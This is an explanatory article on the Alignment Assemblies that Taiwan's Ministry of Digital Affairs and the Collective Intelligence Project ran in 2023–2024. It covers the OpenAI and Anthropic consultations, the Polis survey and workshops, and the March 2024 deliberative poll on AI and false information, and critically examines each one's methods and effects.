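# Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies with the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023–2024

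## How the partnership began and what OpenAI and Anthropic did in it (2023)

In an Alignment Assembly, members of the public give their views on artificial intelligence, and the organisers pass the results to a company or government that can act on them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a US nonprofit, started the programme and ran the first exercises in 2023, two of them with the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), then led by Audrey Tang, joined in May 2023. It held an online survey and two workshops later that year, and a national online assembly of 447 people in March 2024.

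In AI research, alignment means making AI systems follow human intentions and values. CIP and MODA also used the word to mean making AI policy match what the public wants, and they often switched between the two meanings in their documents. Deliberation is discussion in which people hear information and opposing arguments before giving a considered view, which opinion polls do not require. Sortition means choosing participants by lottery so that they resemble the whole population, similar to how courts select juries.

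The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) was founded by Divya Siddarth, who had worked in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) dates the launch to August 2022, but Andresen's article for OpenAI's online forum, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (2023), dates it to 2023. In CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the founders argued for the assemblies on the grounds that policy moves too slowly for a technology spreading this fast, and that a handful of firms following market incentives cannot supply a public vision for it. They proposed taking public views directly to the few organisations that decide how AI develops, within months, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic.

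Taiwan was a natural partner because its government had already tried something similar. In 2015 it used Polis, an online survey in which people vote on one another's short statements, to work out what to do about Uber. Tang later said that arguing over whether Uber was a sharing economy or exploitation of drivers would never have produced agreement by itself. Participants moved beyond this argument by posting statements that both sides could accept, and then adding detail.

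The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) held its first trial in March 2023 around the Summit for Democracy, an intergovernmental meeting backed by the White House. According to *Alignment Assemblies*, CIP's overview of the programme, the trial's question was what policymakers around the world thought generative AI would do to democracy. The most divisive statement in the Polis survey that Tang circulated around the summit was that people who talk about AI killing everyone are only adding to the hype, which one group of voters rejected and the other endorsed.

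On 25 May 2023, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) announced that it had become an official partner of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). MODA said it wanted to build a consensus among Taiwanese people about what they need from AI and what they fear from it. It planned a contest for ideas from July and deliberative workshops in August. The cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI at the time, and MODA expected the exercises to inform policymakers and AI developers. MODA named OpenAI, Anthropic, the research centre GovLab and the research network GETTING-Plurality as CIP's partners rather than its own. The announcement did not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to act on what people in Taiwan said.

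Tang was on both sides of this arrangement. CIP's launch post lists the minister as a member of its five-person Alignment Assemblies team, and CIP's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) records that Tang joined the staff as a senior research fellow in May 2024, the month Tang left the ministry. These ties were public, but they mean that neither CIP's praise of Taiwan's assemblies nor Tang's praise of CIP's method is an outside assessment.

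### Tang's advice to OpenAI

The clearest account of how the process should work is *Conversation with OpenAI*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript of a call between Tang and two people from the company, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Arka Dhar. The transcript is undated, but Tang referred to the March summit as past and a June assembly as upcoming, so the call probably took place in spring 2023.

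Zaremba said OpenAI was considering to what extent a broad group of people could settle questions of AI policy, and wanted to know where systems like Polis fail. Tang proposed a design with several levels. Anyone could help set the agenda online by submitting statements and voting on them. Local meetings would then inform people and involve those a lottery would never reach, using formats that already existed in each place, such as New England town meetings or Indian village assemblies. A group chosen by lot would make the decision. Tang admitted that this last step is expensive, and said Taiwan kept it for controversies where the result needs something like the legitimacy of a referendum.

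The advice came with two conditions. First, the host has to promise beforehand to answer the most widely supported statements point by point, whatever they turn out to be (Tang suggested the top ten, as an example). A host that then fails to answer will look as if it ran a survey for show. Second, OpenAI should let an outside body like the magazine Consumer Reports host the process, so that OpenAI's competitors could take part in the same format.

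Dhar had tried Polis inside OpenAI and noticed that nearly everyone agreed with vague statements, while detailed ones split people. Tang suggested running the survey for about three weeks, because participants start with pleasantries and get to specifics later. Dhar also asked how to find participants who represent humanity and not only the early adopters of a product, and Tang again recommended a lottery. When Zaremba asked for a list of cases where the process had worked and cases where it had not, Tang replied that it always works, in the sense of producing some consensus, and that the real difficulty is whether the people concerned accept the result as legitimate. This answer doesn't give a company much help in deciding whether to adopt the method, because agreement on platitudes would also count as consensus.

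### The OpenAI risk survey

CIP ran its assembly with OpenAI over two weeks in June 2023. OpenAI agreed to be what CIP called a "committed audience", which meant that it would attend a discussion with participants and consider and respond to the findings, but did not promise to adopt them. The subject was which risks of large language models the public most wanted measured and reduced. CIP chose it because the answers could feed into evaluations, the tests that developers run on a model's behaviour. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, gives much the same reason in Andresen's article, saying that AI companies can act on evaluations.

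The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, on a site called AllOurIdeas. Participants repeatedly chose between two statements, and the software ranked every statement by its wins against its losses. Each statement named something a person might want to ensure to make AI safe for the public. Participants could also write their own.

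The final pool held 136 statements, 92 written by CIP and 44 by participants. All five top-ranked statements came from participants. In the first, a participant wished for people to fully understand what these systems are and warned about relying too much on something one does not understand. The second was a call for sufficient regulation. The two lowest-ranked statements were a demand to scrap the regulations and let AI "run wild" and a claim that the systems should be as free to speak as people are. When CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories, the three about handling risks (oversight, understanding and governance) ranked above every category naming a particular risk. Misuse ranked highest among the particular risks. The category averages deserve some caution, since oversight and understanding contained only five statements each, compared with 32 for governance.

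CIP's moderation also limits what the survey shows. CIP removed duplicates and nonsense, but it also removed statements that it "could not action on", and its example is a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. Participants could therefore vote on letting AI run wild, which came last, but not on that call to stop. The survey is decent evidence that Americans preferred regulated AI to unregulated AI, but it did not measure how many would have preferred no AI at all.

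Six participants then met OpenAI in an online discussion. CIP had recruited them from the first few volunteers, so they don't represent a wider group, but they made the top-ranked worry more concrete. One, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people unable to hold a map in their heads, and saw herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT for thinking in the same way.

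In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. Otherwise, it mostly pointed to work already under way, including a grant programme for "democratic inputs" and a network of outside testers, and promised in general terms to support research in line with the recommendations. It named no evaluation that it would create or change, and did not address CIP's recommendation that companies show they are enforcing their rules on acceptable use. The response fell well short of the point-by-point answer Tang had advised. However, the participants' strongest demand was for oversight and regulation, much of which only a government could provide.

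### Collective Constitutional AI

The project with Anthropic went further because it changed a model. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a technique called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the constitution. For each training prompt, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and these choices steer the training. Anthropic's employees had written the existing constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project explained that the technique was attractive because written principles steer the model directly, and the public can write those principles.

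*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the company did not track. The researchers admitted only people who had already read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends, because in pilot runs people without this background had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Participants used a modified version of Polis in which they had to cast up to 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

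Turning the statements into a constitution took many judgement calls. CIP moderated them down to 275. The researchers then ranked these with a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree, and took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. There were two opinion groups, and the resulting cut-off required at least 72% support in each. The researchers merged statements that overlapped and reworded the rest as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

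About half the concepts in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid. The process identified principles on which Americans already agreed and left out those on which they disagreed. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's own account, reports that one rejected statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two opinion groups disagreed about both.

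*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, credits the experiment with pointing towards a more democratic kind of alignment but objects, in its discussion of who would govern the model, that it is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, since a bare majority would not have got a statement past the cut-off. But the cut-off protected only opinion groups large enough for the software to detect. The software detected two, and a minority scattered across both had no veto.

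The researchers next trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One used the public's, and the other, the control, used Anthropic's. On a standard bias test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine social dimensions, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called the difference "clear but small". The models were nearly equal in general ability. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4% for the control, and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 85.2%.

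On one result the two accounts differ. Anthropic's post of October 2023 reported that people who chatted with the models found no significant difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The later paper gives the control model 22 points for harmlessness and the public model 0, on a scale where the margin of error is about 9, and calls the gap only just significant. (The paper's table labels the same row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, so it is hard to put much weight on the number in either direction.)

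The two models also differed in how they answered. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was real, while the control declined to answer. On political survey questions, the public model refused to give an opinion more often. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this measures whether the model follows its constitution, and they had no test for that. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles by itself, and they name discussion between participants as a future improvement. The 1,002 participants voted on one another's sentences without talking to each other, and neither company's exercise included a deliberating group chosen by lottery, which was central to Tang's design.

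### What reached a released model

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has claimed more for this experiment than Anthropic's documents support. In *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024), published in March 2024, the month Anthropic released Claude 3, CIP wrote that the model "was based on the constitution we created". Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical description of the release, gives the public a much smaller role. Most of the principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. The company added one from the public exercise, which tells the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. One principle in a commercial product is still a real effect, and more than most public consultations on AI have demonstrably achieved, but Anthropic chose which principle to add to its own constitution.

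Both companies' panels consisted entirely of Americans. Taiwan contributed its experience and the help of its minister, Tang, whom Huang and colleagues thank for support and guidance. A later statement by Tang made Taiwan's role less clear by naming OpenAI and Anthropic among the ministry's collaborators and then saying "we've conducted four alignment assemblies", a count that seems to include the exercises with American participants.

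The Collective Intelligence Project's own list of results from 2023 gives no sign that any company trained or tested a model on what Taiwanese participants said. It describes Taiwan's assembly as having identified public preferences for government policy, and its only entry about training a model is the American constitution. On the call with OpenAI, Tang complained that GPT-4 could speak only one of Taiwan's 20 national languages, and Dhar said OpenAI could explore the kind of additional training it had done for Icelandic. That would have taught a model Taiwanese languages rather than trained it on Taiwanese opinions about AI.

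### Who sets the questions

The main objection to such exercises is that the company makes the important decisions before consulting the public. Moats and Ganguly develop this objection in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, a study of OpenAI's grant programme, which paid ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of consulting the public. They interviewed members of several teams and compared all ten teams' reports with OpenAI's original call. OpenAI had asked for methods that could scale and gave a system modelled on Polis as an example. Most teams responded with variations on Polis that produced general principles for a single general-purpose model. Moats and Ganguly conclude that if the owner fixes a model's purpose beforehand, the process will be "participatory in name only". They also report that Marci Harris, of the civic technology group POPVOX, considers consultation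 without binding force merely market research.

Moats and Ganguly did not study CIP's exercises, but much of their argument applies to them. OpenAI's survey started from the premise of making AI safe, and the moderators removed the suggestion of not having AI at all. In the Anthropic project, they removed a statement about barring people with criminal records from using AI because, they said, it did not concern the model's values. Questions about who may use AI, or whether a company should build it, were outside the exercises from the start. But participants were harder to steer than the argument suggests. CIP wrote two thirds of the statements in the OpenAI survey, with evaluations in mind, yet the public's own statements took the top five places and shifted the findings towards governance. The company still controlled how it responded to those findings.

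CIP does not seem to have answered Moats and Ganguly directly, but it had already conceded much of their case in a roadmap published before their paper. CIP wrote that there is "more to democracy than public input", and that democratic AI would need institutions able to compel action in the public interest. Huang and colleagues likewise warn that their method does not cover decisions about how a company is organised or governed, and could do harm by distracting from them. By the end of 2024, CIP was calling it a fantasy that aligning single models to human values could ensure collective benefit, and had published work on how AI companies might democratise their own governance. It still defended consulting the public, provided that someone with power had to act on the results.

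OpenAI has continued to gather public input since then, running the work itself. In its pilot studies, around 1,000 people reviewed how its models behaved and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide and compares their views with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI revised it in response to some of their disagreements. The 2023 panel was all American, and OpenAI's response to it did not change the rules themselves. In 2025 OpenAI still wrote the first draft and decided which objections to accept. In a later explanation of its approach to the Spec, OpenAI lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback it is investing in.

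Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the document discusses whether an AI system might be conscious, and that Anthropic describes it as its current thinking, which it expects to revise.

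## The online survey and the workshops in Taipei and Tainan (July to September 2023)

Taiwan's first assembly had two stages. In July 2023 MODA ran a Polis survey on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) alongside its Ideathon, a public contest for ideas about the future. A team from National Chengchi University used the answers to choose topics for two workshops, in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September.

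### How Polis finds agreement

The organiser of a Polis survey writes an opening question and a few starting statements. In a call with OpenAI, transcribed by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang described the nine starting statements used in the 2015 survey on Uber. Three were about the participant (whether they drive for a living, for example), three came from ministries that disagreed with one another, and three summed up the positions of the taxi union, Uber and the rural transport co-operatives. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's.

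*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Polis's developers, describes how the software processes votes. The software builds a table with a row for each voter and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most voters don't see every statement, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted fewer than seven times.

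With 100 statements, each voter has a position in 100 dimensions, too many to plot. The software uses a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the two directions along which voters differ most, and plots every voter as a point on the flat map these directions define. People who vote alike land close together. In the Uber survey the two directions captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in the votes, so the map left out more than 70% of it. The software then sorts the points into groups, trying every number of groups from two to five and keeping the number that gives the tightest and best-separated ones.

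Group-informed consensus is a score for how well a statement does in every group. For each group, the software divides the number of agree votes plus 1 by the number of all votes plus 2. The result is close to the group's share of agreement, but it starts at one half when nobody has voted, which stops two or three votes from counting as unanimity. The software then multiplies the groups' results together. In this invented example, group A has 100 voters and group B has 10:

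| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90 of 100 | 2 of 10 | 84% | 91/102 × 3/12 ≈ 0.22 |
| Statement 2 | 70 of 100 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 71/102 × 8/12 ≈ 0.46 |

Statement 1 would win an ordinary vote. Statement 2 gets the higher score because most of the small group supports it too.

The score depends on how the software groups participants, and those groups are less reliable than they look on the map. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis surveys and found that the software always creates at least two groups, however much people agree. Each calculation also starts from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes came in. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it differed from the published number in 42 of 112 surveys.

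### Can identical voters distort the result?

Tang told OpenAI that Polis is "clone proof". Tang said that if 10,000 people joined and voted identically, the software would combine them into one point on the map, and they could not make a smaller group disappear.

This is partly right. A large group cannot push a statement to the top over a small group's objections. If 10,000 people joined group A in the example above and all agreed with statement 1, group A's support would rise to nearly 100%, but group B's would not change, and the score would rise only from 0.22 to 0.25.

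It can, however, greatly lower a statement's score. Suppose 100 people join and all disagree with statement 2. The score falls from 0.46 to about 0.05 if the software places them in group B, or to about 0.23 if it places them in group A. Identical voters share a point on the map, but each person at that point counts toward the score. They also affect the map, because the software calculates it from a table with a row for each voter, and the method Small and colleagues describe has no step for merging identical rows. Tang's claim is therefore false as a general claim about the results.

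The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, is more cautious. Its *Gaming Polis* acknowledges "multiple ways" of gaming the system and adds that many would be easy to spot in the data. In *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, a September 2023 keynote, Tang said the ministry's version of Polis for that year's survey could check participants through outside sign-on systems. Such checks make fake accounts harder to create, but they don't stop real people from agreeing to vote together. The university team reported no attempt of either kind.

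### What the survey found

By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes, about 21 each, and proposed 126 statements. The software sorted 260 of them into three groups. The other 143 people had probably voted fewer than seven times. The team's results, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, include the statements below, shortened here. The team gave no disagreement figures for the most popular statements.

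| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should label the sources it draws on | 95% | – | 145 |
| Public servants need training before they use AI in their duties | 92% | – | 166 |
| The final judgement on AI matters belongs to humans | 92% | – | 152 |
| AI standards should reflect many cultures, not one country's views | 88% | – | 171 |
| Fear of new technology is exaggerated, and people need not understand it to benefit | 55% | 34% | 185 |
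| Overreliance on AI may harm students' social skills | 53% | 25% | 189 |
| Once AI is everywhere, the world will give up on truth | 42% | 36% | 183 |
| Government use of AI to carry out its duties is trustworthy | 36% | 5% | 48 |

The statements about labelling sources and training officials were specific enough for a government to act on. Other popular statements were closer to the platitudes that OpenAI's Arka Dhar had noticed when trying Polis. For example, 94% agreed that people should use AI with a positive attitude and learn to use it well together. Agreement is also normal on Polis, where Gelauff found that about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis's standard settings add to this by showing a statement more often the more people agree with it.

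The figure on government use of AI deserves the least weight, although it looks the most striking. It rests on 48 votes, so 36% is about 17 people. If only 5% disagreed, most of the rest must have passed, which would suggest uncertainty rather than distrust. The 5% may also be a misprint, since the team listed the statement among the most divisive and every other statement on that list drew at least 13% disagreement. The report has other inconsistencies, such as giving 166 votes for the statement on training officials in one place and 155 in another.

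The team described one of the three groups as optimistic about AI tools, one as fairly neutral, and one as more concerned with human interaction. It found no significant conflict between them and summed up the majority view as positive towards generative AI but in favour of controls for certain industries.

The voters do not seem to have been a cross-section of internet users, although the team called them "netizens". Before the survey, Tang told OpenAI that only people who had entered the Ideathon, for instance with an imagined news report from 2040, would receive an invitation. In a speech later that year, *Democratizing AI* (2023), Yen-Lin Huang, who worked with Tang on the project, also described the survey as collecting the views of Ideathon attendees. Tang defended this kind of filter as a way to get more thoughtful statements. It is reasonable for collecting ideas but a poor way to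 measure how common an opinion is.

Polis may not be meant for measuring opinion. The Computational Democracy Project accepts in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that it is reasonable to ask whether Polis surveys a population or builds consensus within it. Participants may see the results while they are still voting, which can influence their answers.

### Talk to the City

MODA also displayed the survey through Talk to the City, an AI Objectives Institute tool that groups opinions by their content. Polis uses only the votes, not the wording of statements, so it worked in Chinese without adaptation.

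The institute's Deger Turan demonstrated the tool to Tang and ministry staff in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*. A language model first extracts the separate arguments from the material. The software converts each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups arguments with similar numbers into clusters. The language model then labels each cluster based on its theme and what distinguishes it from the others. Users see each opinion as a dot and can also chat with a cluster. When they do, the software passes the cluster's statements to the language model, which answers as if it were someone who held those views.

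Tang had described such a cluster to OpenAI as "a virtual persona of sorts". Turan was more careful, asking whether the AI would represent a community accurately and answering, "Not necessarily. Probably not." Turan recommended the chat as a research aid, for example to find where two clusters disagree. That seems the right use, since no survey participant wrote or voted on the model's replies.

### Inside the workshops

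Each workshop opened with a play by the university team. In one scene, an office worker enters AI-generated images in a photo competition a few hours before the deadline, and a judge discovers that parts of them come from other people's work. In another, pupils use a classmate's AI program to make a fake picture of him crying. His parent complains to the school's dean, who is busy using AI to write official documents.

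Participants then sat at six tables, each with its own topic: government's internal use of AI, regulation, identifying false information, open data, intellectual property, and the effects on education and thinking. The team planned to seat ten people at each table: six from relevant communities, two experts and two facilitators. It matched experts to topics in their field and assigned volunteers at random. In the morning the groups listed the benefits and problems of AI for individuals, affected groups and the country. In the afternoon they proposed laws, government programmes and competitions in response. The groups reported to one another after each round.

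Participants asked whether employees or their employers would benefit when AI saves work. They called for training but did not settle how to divide the gains. Most groups at one workshop thought it necessary to be able to trace data and content to their source, while a few did not. The other workshop strongly recommended compulsory marks on AI-generated work. Participants wanted clear regulations within which companies could innovate, and they wanted companies and the public to help decide the limits. They also suggested regular public hearings and internal review committees at companies.

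Participants at the two workshops disagreed about whether contests should judge AI-assisted entries separately. Most people at one saw no need as long as entrants declared how much AI they had used, whereas those at the other favoured separate categories. According to the university report, one of the topics would shape the submission rules for the next Ideathon, the contest from which most participants had come.

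Staff at the university also used AI to transcribe and summarise the discussions. According to National Chengchi University's *International College of Innovation Participates in 'Democratizing AI Futures' Social Dialogue* (2023), the summaries showed that the discussions in Taipei focused on ethics, while those in Tainan focused on practical uses and whether the law could keep up.

### How far this was the public

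The two workshops drew 95 people. Of these, 61% were men, about 40% were aged 18 to 29, and more than 60% worked in digital technology or design. Around 42% came from schools or government think tanks, and another 17% from government. Most had contributed to the Ideathon and then volunteered, and the rest were experts the organisers had invited. MODA first recruited people at random, by text message, for the 2024 assembly.

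CIP's roadmap nonetheless says the exercise "formally identified public preferences" for Taiwan's policy on generative AI, but the university results it links to don't support that. The university team wrote that participants came from specific target groups, and advised organisers to consider more diverse designs for future discussions of similar topics. It suggested systematic or purposive sampling where an event needs to represent society. It also doubted that its format suited the subject, because many participants lacked the experience to analyse AI in practice, and recommended narrower discussions with people from a particular occupation or industry.

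The team was not consistent about this. Elsewhere in the same report, it said most participants had professional insight into the issues and were sufficient to serve as "the legitimate foundation and primary reference for national governance". That claim is hard to accept given the membership figures. The exercise is better evidence of what worried people who already followed AI closely, and of which policies they could agree on after a day's discussion.

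The team also acknowledged that it had little control over what officials did with the conclusions. It wrote that any effect on policy was "yet to be determined" and that participants would find it hard to follow how officials used their conclusions. The commitments in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* were more general than the point-by-point answers Tang had recommended to OpenAI. MODA said it would work with a think tank of the National Science and Technology Council on rules and training for the government's use of AI. This matched one of the survey's most popular demands, but MODA set no deadline and did not say which recommendations it accepted.

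### The missing constitution

MODA also said it would use the two discussions to adjust a language model and develop Taiwan's own AI. The model was TAIDE, which the government was developing for users of traditional Chinese. In the conversation with Turan, Tang said the ministry was using the workshop transcripts to "constitutionally align TAIDE". Turan asked whether this meant the method Anthropic uses, and Tang said it did. In a 2024 talk, Tang described the work as finished, saying that the workshops had co-created a constitutional document for TAIDE's training and that anyone could download the pilot model.

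None of these accounts gives the document's text, its authors or the number of principles in it. The university's report contains policy recommendations, not principles for a model. Turning the recommendations into principles would have taken a good deal of judgement, because a question about who gains from saved labour is harder to convert into an instruction for a chatbot than a demand that AI label its sources.

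Tang's remarks are reasonable evidence that people in Taiwan worked on something similar to the American experiment with Anthropic. But the existence of a pilot model does not show that the workshops influenced it. Without the document or a comparison with a control model, there is no way to tell whether what people said in Taipei and Tainan changed any of TAIDE's answers.

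## The national online assembly on AI and false information (March 2024)

In 2024 MODA invited people at random instead of using volunteers from its own contest. The assembly discussed information integrity, meaning the accuracy and traceability of online information, and in particular what large platforms such as Facebook should do about false information made with AI. MODA and the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-backed research body, commissioned the assembly from a team at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University. The university's *范玫芳特聘教授簡歷* (2025), the curriculum vitae of project leader Mei-Fang Fan, dates the work from February to June 2024. Fan's team ran the event with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

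### How Deliberative Polling works

Deliberative Polling, a method from the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, tries to find out what the public would think after hearing the arguments, whereas respondents to an ordinary poll may be considering the question for the first time. The organisers survey a random sample, give its members a briefing with the case for and against each proposal, and divide them into small groups for discussion. The groups put questions to a panel of experts. Participants then retake the survey, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers. The groups do not have to agree. Unlike Polis users, participants can talk to one another, but they rate only proposals that the organisers have written.

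Small groups usually need trained moderators, which limits how many people can take part. Alice Siu, who helps run the Stanford centre, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the dream was to have hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once, but that training enough moderators would be too hard. Fishkin, Siu and the engineer Ashish Goel therefore developed a video platform with an automated moderator, and MODA used the platform for all the groups in the 2024 assembly.

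### Recruitment by text message

MODA sent the invitation to 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers. It came from 111, a number reserved for the government, so that people could tell it from a scam. At least one recipient still had doubts and sent the message to Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site. A contributor there judged it very probably genuine because of the sender's number and the government web address. Tang told British officials and consultants in a spring 2024 call that the message reached about 170,000 numbers, according to a transcript published in the online archive SayIt.

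The text on Cofacts is an invitation to fill in a form and register for an online assembly on 23 March. But Tang later described it as one simple question about how people felt about the threat to information integrity, and said that "thousands" then volunteered. The main published record, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports 1,760 valid replies, which is 0.9% of the messages sent, or about 1% of those that arrived.

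The organisers used stratified random sampling to choose at least 400 people from those willing to take part. They sorted the respondents by gender, age and place of residence, and drew from each category in proportion to its share of Taiwan's population. They also wanted 53.6% of the sample to be people who need a computer or the internet at work, because a government study had found that share among employees.

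Separately, the organisers set out to recruit about 50 digital professionals, who would fill five separate groups. They sent the questionnaire to digital and news media companies and shared it on social networks. On the day there were 12 groups of professionals, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) reports in *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly* that Tang put the number of practitioners at 120. Some of them may have come through the text messages, since 573 of the 1,760 valid replies were from digital practitioners, but MODA does not give the number who came by each route.

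### The afternoon of 23 March

Seven academics and experts had reviewed the briefing booklet in February. It introduced generative AI and set out arguments for and against each proposal. On the day, participants also watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each. In all, 447 people attended, in 44 groups of about ten, and discussed four questions:

1. Should large platforms regulate themselves more strictly, or should the government supervise them more closely?
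2. How should large platforms use AI to help people analyse new threats to information integrity?
3. How should they use AI to help users maintain information integrity?
4. How should they use AI to raise the standards of information integrity?

MODA's staff described the moderator to the British visitors as an "AI robot" at the head of each table. Most of the software's documented tasks are modest. According to *Online Deliberation Platform*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants join a queue to speak and the software keeps them to a timed agenda. It also encourages quieter members to speak, checks for abusive language and transcribes the discussion live. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, call the platform "self-moderating" because it works without a human moderator.

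According to Liu's case record of the event, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), each group then chose the two questions it most wanted to ask the experts. MODA sorted the questions that came up into ten concerns. Participants wanted to know how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and whether the fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. They also asked how a government could judge whether AI-generated content was true without suppressing free speech, and whether citizens would help make the rules or leave them to experts. Several of these questions are harder than any in the survey, which mostly asked whether people supported a measure, not how it would work.

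### Opinions before and after

Of the 447 people who attended, 436 completed both surveys. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the organisers counted 6 or above as support, 5 as neutral and 4 or below as opposition. The table shows seven of the 17 policy proposals for which MODA published results. The evaluation centre in the fifth proposal is the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC), which the ministry opened in December 2023 to test AI systems.

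| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-made content | about 89% | +2.6 |
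| The evaluation centre should test language models for information integrity | 87.9% | not given |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until review and correction | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The first two rows are the survey results most relevant to the first discussion question, but they don't settle it. At least 71% of participants must have agreed with both statements for the totals to be this high, even though two parties cannot both bear the primary responsibility. Participants rated each statement separately and didn't have to choose between them.

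As the Ministry of Digital Affairs words it, the proposal in the first row does not mention self-regulation, but the ministry and Liu both summarise the result as 85% support for stronger self-regulation by platforms. A person could want platforms to be responsible and also want the government to punish them when they fail, and the support for fines suggests that many did.

Support for most proposals was already very high before anyone had discussed them. After the discussion, it fell for 14 of the 17, usually by less than ten points, but stayed at or above 75% for every proposal except algorithm disclosure. A Japanese reader's note, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, points out that demands on the platforms became milder, and the organisers wrote that attitudes became more cautious. In April, Tang told AI companies that several measures had "overwhelming support after deliberation".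 This was accurate about the level of support, but the deliberation had not produced it. The deliberation was still useful because it showed that most of the support remained after an afternoon of hearing counterarguments.

The small changes are harder to interpret. MODA's summary highlights the 2.6-point rise in support for detecting AI-made content, but that is about 11 people out of 436. Support for a very similar proposal, that platforms should automatically detect and label such content, fell by 4.4 points. The organisers say they tested the changes for statistical significance, but the published report gives no test results for individual proposals. It seems safest to treat changes of two or three points as no change.

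The share of participants who saw AI as having a positive effect on daily life also rose from 67.2% to 76.5%, and the share who saw a negative effect rose from 16.1% to 34.9%. These were separate questions, so both shares could rise. The discussion seems to have strengthened participants' views of both AI's benefits and its harms. Their average score on factual questions rose from 3.48 to 3.97.

Trust in MODA rose by 9.2 points to 68.2%. Tang told the British visitors that the organisers had measured trust because legislators were asking whether the public trusted the ministry to hold platforms like Facebook to account. Tang then cited support of "more than 85%", but this matches the figure for the policy proposals, not the one for trust. The rise may have had little to do with MODA's record. Trust in scholars and experts rose by 9.8 points and trust in people in the community by 8.2, so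 enjoying the event may have made participants more trusting in general.

### The fall in support for disclosing algorithms

The share of participants who wanted to require platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data fell from about 83% before the discussion to 55.6% afterwards, a net loss of about 120 people. The next largest fall, in support for educational messages in users' feeds, was 9.3 points. MODA's report lists the result without explaining it and leaves it out of its summary.

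The most likely explanation is that participants heard or read objections they had not thought of. The booklet contained arguments against every proposal, and two obvious objections here are that fraudsters could use a published algorithm to avoid detection and that companies would lose trade secrets. But this is a guess, because the published report doesn't include the booklet's arguments or quote what the groups said about it. The platform transcribed the discussions, so the organisers could have looked for the reason there.

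The fall also doesn't mean that 27.5% of participants came to oppose disclosure, because somebody who moved from 6 to 5 on the scale went from supporter to neutral. MODA does not publish the neutral and opposing shares for this proposal.

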